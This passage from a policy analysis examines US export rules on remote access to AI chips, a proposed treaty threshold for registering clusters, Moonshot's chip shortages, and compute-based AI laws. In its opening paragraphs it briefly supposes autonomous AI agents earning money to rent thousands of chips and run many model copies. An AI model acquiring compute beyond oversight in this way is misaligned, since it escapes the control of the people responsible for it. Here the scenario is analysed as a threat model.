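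The opposing view is that outsiders would be shut out of most of these chips and would fall steadily further behind. Five companies own 71% of the stock and can turn customers away, which supports the first claim. The second is supported by Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic would spend about 230 times as much in a year as it costs to rent 10,000 H100s. Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument about efficiency also supports the second claim, because a better algorithm or chip helps whoever already has the most hardware.

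The leaders' share could also grow. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total only triples. They would have about 80% within five years. But the total would then be 243 times today's, so the remaining fifth would be almost 50 times all the computing power that exists now. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without a transformation of the economy. The illustration still shows that outsiders could run more copies even after losing most of their share.

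Both views can be right because they concern different dangers. The danger from an attack that needs only a fixed level of skill, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, depends on how many copies somebody can run, and 312 copies of K3 is a lot for that purpose. Anyone competing with the leading laboratories to make new discoveries would need a large share of the world's AI chips, so METR's 10,000 H100s would help very little.

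The disagreement over the number of copies is mostly about money. A group or an agent with $175 million a year could probably rent 10,000 H100s from smaller cloud companies, unless those companies refused too. Chip counts don't show whether agents with minimal abilities could earn that much. The agents would also have to keep adding chips to maintain their share of the world's capacity for agents. If that capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, a cluster that stayed at 10,000 H100s would have about 1/21 of its original share after two years.

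## The US rule on rented chips and proposals to register clusters

Most developers who need thousands of AI chips rent at least some of them, so they depend on companies that can refuse to serve them. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A treaty proposed in 2025 would require every sizable cluster to be registered, whoever uses it. Both measure clusters by calculation speed, which works fairly well for training a model but badly for running one.

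### What the rule covers

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia's best chips abroad even if it couldn't legally buy them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, decided in 2009 that export law did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The bureau repeated this in 2014.

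The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap by controlling the chips in the data center. It applies when a data center supplies a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

| Situation | Who needs a license |
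|---|---|
| New chips are going to a data center that will supply such a company | Whoever exports the chips or passes them on, if they know about the customer |
| A data center takes on such a customer after it has received its chips | The data center's owner or operator, or another party to the transfer |
| A data center already had such a customer before the rule came out | The data center, by about February 17, 2027 |
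| Advanced chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, for any customer | The exporter, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States |

The last row concerns countries where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up with someone else. American companies are exempt from that requirement only if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule on Chinese customers exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick social media posts. The bureau reviews applications from data centers with Chinese customers case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

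US export law often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that this exemption doesn't apply here, so a server assembled in Taiwan is covered if it contains one of the listed American chips.

### A threshold of 758 H100s

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP:

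TPP of one chip = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824. That puts the threshold at about 758 H100s or 330 B200s. The 32 H100s Hyperstack used to hold one copy of Kimi K3 come to 4% of the threshold.

A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can still serve a moderate number of users, but it would be slower to train the next large model. With 758 H100s, it could run 23 copies of K3. It could also train a model like Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 758 H100s could perform in 115 days at 40% of their peak speed. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take just over a year.

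Linked data centers count as one. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Eight distant sites training one model with Decoupled DiLoCo would probably meet that description. Cloud companies with many sites will have to work out which sites the bureau would add together. The firm expects this to be a major subject of public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

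### Moonshot's rented chips

Moonshot gives away its model weights but needs other companies' chips to train its models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, adds that Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027, and one source told Reuters that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

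Faisal also repeats a report by The Information that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. B300s rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, $150 million would pay for about 2,400 of them for a year, roughly seven times the threshold. In about seven weeks, they could do the training that takes 758 H100s a year. The contract length and chip type are unknown, but a deal of this size would almost certainly have needed a license.

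Moonshot is now looking for chips in Europe, but this may not help much because the rule on Chinese customers applies to data centers anywhere.

The forecast of a year or more calls for some caution because it comes from unnamed sources and assumes that Moonshot loses all its foreign chips. The rule allows licenses and doesn't cover smaller rentals, and existing suppliers have until February to obtain a license. Delays can also have causes other than chips. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and according to The Business Times it was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

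If the forecast is right, the delay would affect users of Moonshot's models gradually. The company's newest major model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year, so people who rely on its downloads would fall about three months further behind.

Moonshot was short of chips before the rule. On July 19, three days after it announced K3, the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. It said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and nearly filled its clusters. It promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reprints the notice, and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) quotes it in English.

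The reports of a pause are accurate, but it happened because Moonshot lacked chips to answer users. It is not evidence that training had slowed, although a chip that answers users can't train K4 at the same time. Eight days after the pause, Moonshot released the weights. Other companies could then serve K3 on their own chips, so a shortage at Moonshot no longer limited everyone who wanted to use the model.

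### Copies that people have already downloaded

The rule doesn't affect a copy of K3 on a computer that somebody already owns. It controls the movement of chips and their use to supply Chinese companies, so it doesn't cover a hospital in Spain that runs K3 on its own server. If Moonshot lost every chip it rents, the hospital could keep running its copy, but newer versions would arrive later.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export control on model weights, including weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. According to King & Spalding, a law firm, it excluded open-weight models and any closed model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. K3, an open-weight model, would have been exempt. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally removes the category for model weights.

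The new rule may still affect somebody who has the weights but no hardware. A Brazilian company that wants to buy an eight-chip B300 server to run K3 now has to wait for the exporter to get a license, even if the company has no connection with China.

### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, proposed a draft treaty. It would require countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about a fiftieth of the American threshold, and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. These requirements would apply to owners of every nationality.

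The limit makes sense for training. The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40% of peak speed would take five years to reach. Even a participant in an internet training run might have to register, since each of Covenant-72B's peers had a server with eight B200s, which counts as about 18 H100s.

The treaty's limit is based on computing speed, so it would treat two clusters the same even if only one had enough memory to run a given model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, too little for K3's 1,561 GB of weights. Sixteen H200s calculate about as fast but have 2,256 GB, enough to hold K3 at its original precision. The table shows the largest cluster of each chip that would stay unregistered, using the H100-equivalents from the previous section. The last column adds a hypothetical second limit of 1,280 GB of memory.

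| Chip | Most chips within 16 H100-equivalents | Their memory | Copies of K3 at original precision | Most chips if memory is also limited to 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 0 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB | 1 | 9 |
| B200 | 6 | 1,080 GB | 0 | 6 |
| B300 | 6 | 1,728 GB | 1, if split by layers | 4 |
| H20 | 106 | 10,176 GB | 3 | 13 |

The H20 is the clearest example of the problem, because it is slow at arithmetic but has plenty of memory. An owner could run three copies of K3 on unregistered H20s at a reasonable speed. If there were also a limit on memory, none of the unregistered clusters could hold K3 as Moonshot released it.

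### What a memory limit would catch

A memory limit has to be adjusted as models' memory needs change. Unsloth's 861 GB version of K3 would fit within 1,280 GB, and it probably keeps most of the original's ability. The limit would have to be below 540 GB to exclude the smallest working version, and two B300s together have more memory than that. No workable limit could exclude a good 27-billion-parameter model, because it fits on a gaming card.

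Regulators would also have to decide which memory counts. A limit on all memory could cover many ordinary business servers, which have more than a terabyte of main memory for databases. A limit on only the memory in data center accelerators would miss four linked Mac Studios with 2,048 GB, which can hold the original K3 but have far less computing power than one H100. Regulators could count any memory that a processor reads faster than, say, 500 GB per second, which would include the Macs and leave out older servers. But some new servers read ordinary memory faster than that, so officials would have to raise the figure regularly.

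Export officials already use a limit of this kind for individual chips. Since January 2026, sellers have been able to ask for case-by-case approval to ship a chip from the United States to China if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is under both limits, while the B200 exceeds them. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the company ships to American customers. Bandwidth affects how fast a chip can generate text but not whether a model fits in its memory, so a rule about clusters would need to count memory capacity too. Under the November rule, neither bandwidth nor memory capacity counts toward whether a data center's supply is significant. A Chinese customer just below that rule's threshold could run 23 copies of K3 on H100s or 47 on H200s.

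### Laws that count training compute

The best-known AI laws set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model, not to run it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires their developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents.

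A model's training compute is useful for deciding which developers should test their models before release. It doesn't show who can use a model afterward or on what scale, because it is the same whether one person runs the model or the whole December 2025 stock of chips runs 490,000 copies.

Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to a model's ability. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as it used for K2, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold and about a tenth of the Californian one. Most Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, also fall below the Californian threshold. Hardware limits have a similar weakness, since better algorithms let the same 16 H100s train a better model every year.

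### The case for these rules

Rules about chips work best on people who rent them, and leading developers rent a lot of them. The American rule could slow a company that gives its model away, which would be hard to do with a ban on downloading once thousands of people have the file. The rule also needs the cooperation of only a fairly small number of businesses. Data centers have a reason to cooperate because they want to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and the bureau can threaten those that ignore the rule with "future export restrictions".

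Registration would give governments better information than today's outside estimates of chip ownership. Governments would know where the large clusters are before an emergency in which they might need to ask the owners to stop running a particular model. Registration could start with the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

The work would grow quickly after that. Outside China, smaller cloud companies, universities and other owners besides the largest firms had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they had split all of these into clusters just big enough to register, there would have been about 200,000. The real number must be much lower because many of the chips are in large data centers, but it could still be tens of thousands.

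### Cost, privacy and enforcement

Foreign data centers lose customers because of the American rule. The Business Times links to a report that Asian data centers are looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. It also reports that the rent for a B300 fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, though factors other than the rule may have contributed. The lower rent slightly benefits everyone else who rents chips.

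Data centers must also investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. This is routine for a large cloud company, but a small one may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection. The treaty would cover even smaller operators. For example, a design firm with two eight-chip B300 servers would have to register, and might have to move them to a monitored building.

That would take away one of the main reasons for owning a server. Hospitals and law firms run their own models so that confidential text never leaves the building. A register that lists only the owner, the address and the number of chips reveals little about how the chips are used, but inspectors checking that a cluster isn't doing a banned training run have to learn something about its work. The American rule raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the operator of a data center that relies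 on the exemption for recommender systems has to know what its Chinese customer is running. A simple limit on hardware is less precise but reveals less about what the chips are used for.

Enforcement gets harder as the threshold falls. A government can inspect a few hundred large sites, but it can't regularly visit tens of thousands of small ones, so it would have to rely on sales records and owners' declarations. Officials would also have to trace the millions of chips that chipmakers have already sold.

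The American rule depends on what exporters and data centers know about their customers, and on how much they need American approval. A data center that plans to expand has a strong reason to comply, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose by breaking the rule, and those chips can last for years. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, because the bureau makes "contestable assertions" on that question.

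Limiting developers' access to chips could even make capable models easier to spread. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, a developer short of chips has matched those larger models with one that needs about a quarter of K3's memory at the same precision. At 4.5 bits per weight, GLM-5.4 would need about 420 GB and fit on two B300s, within both the speed and the memory limits in the table.
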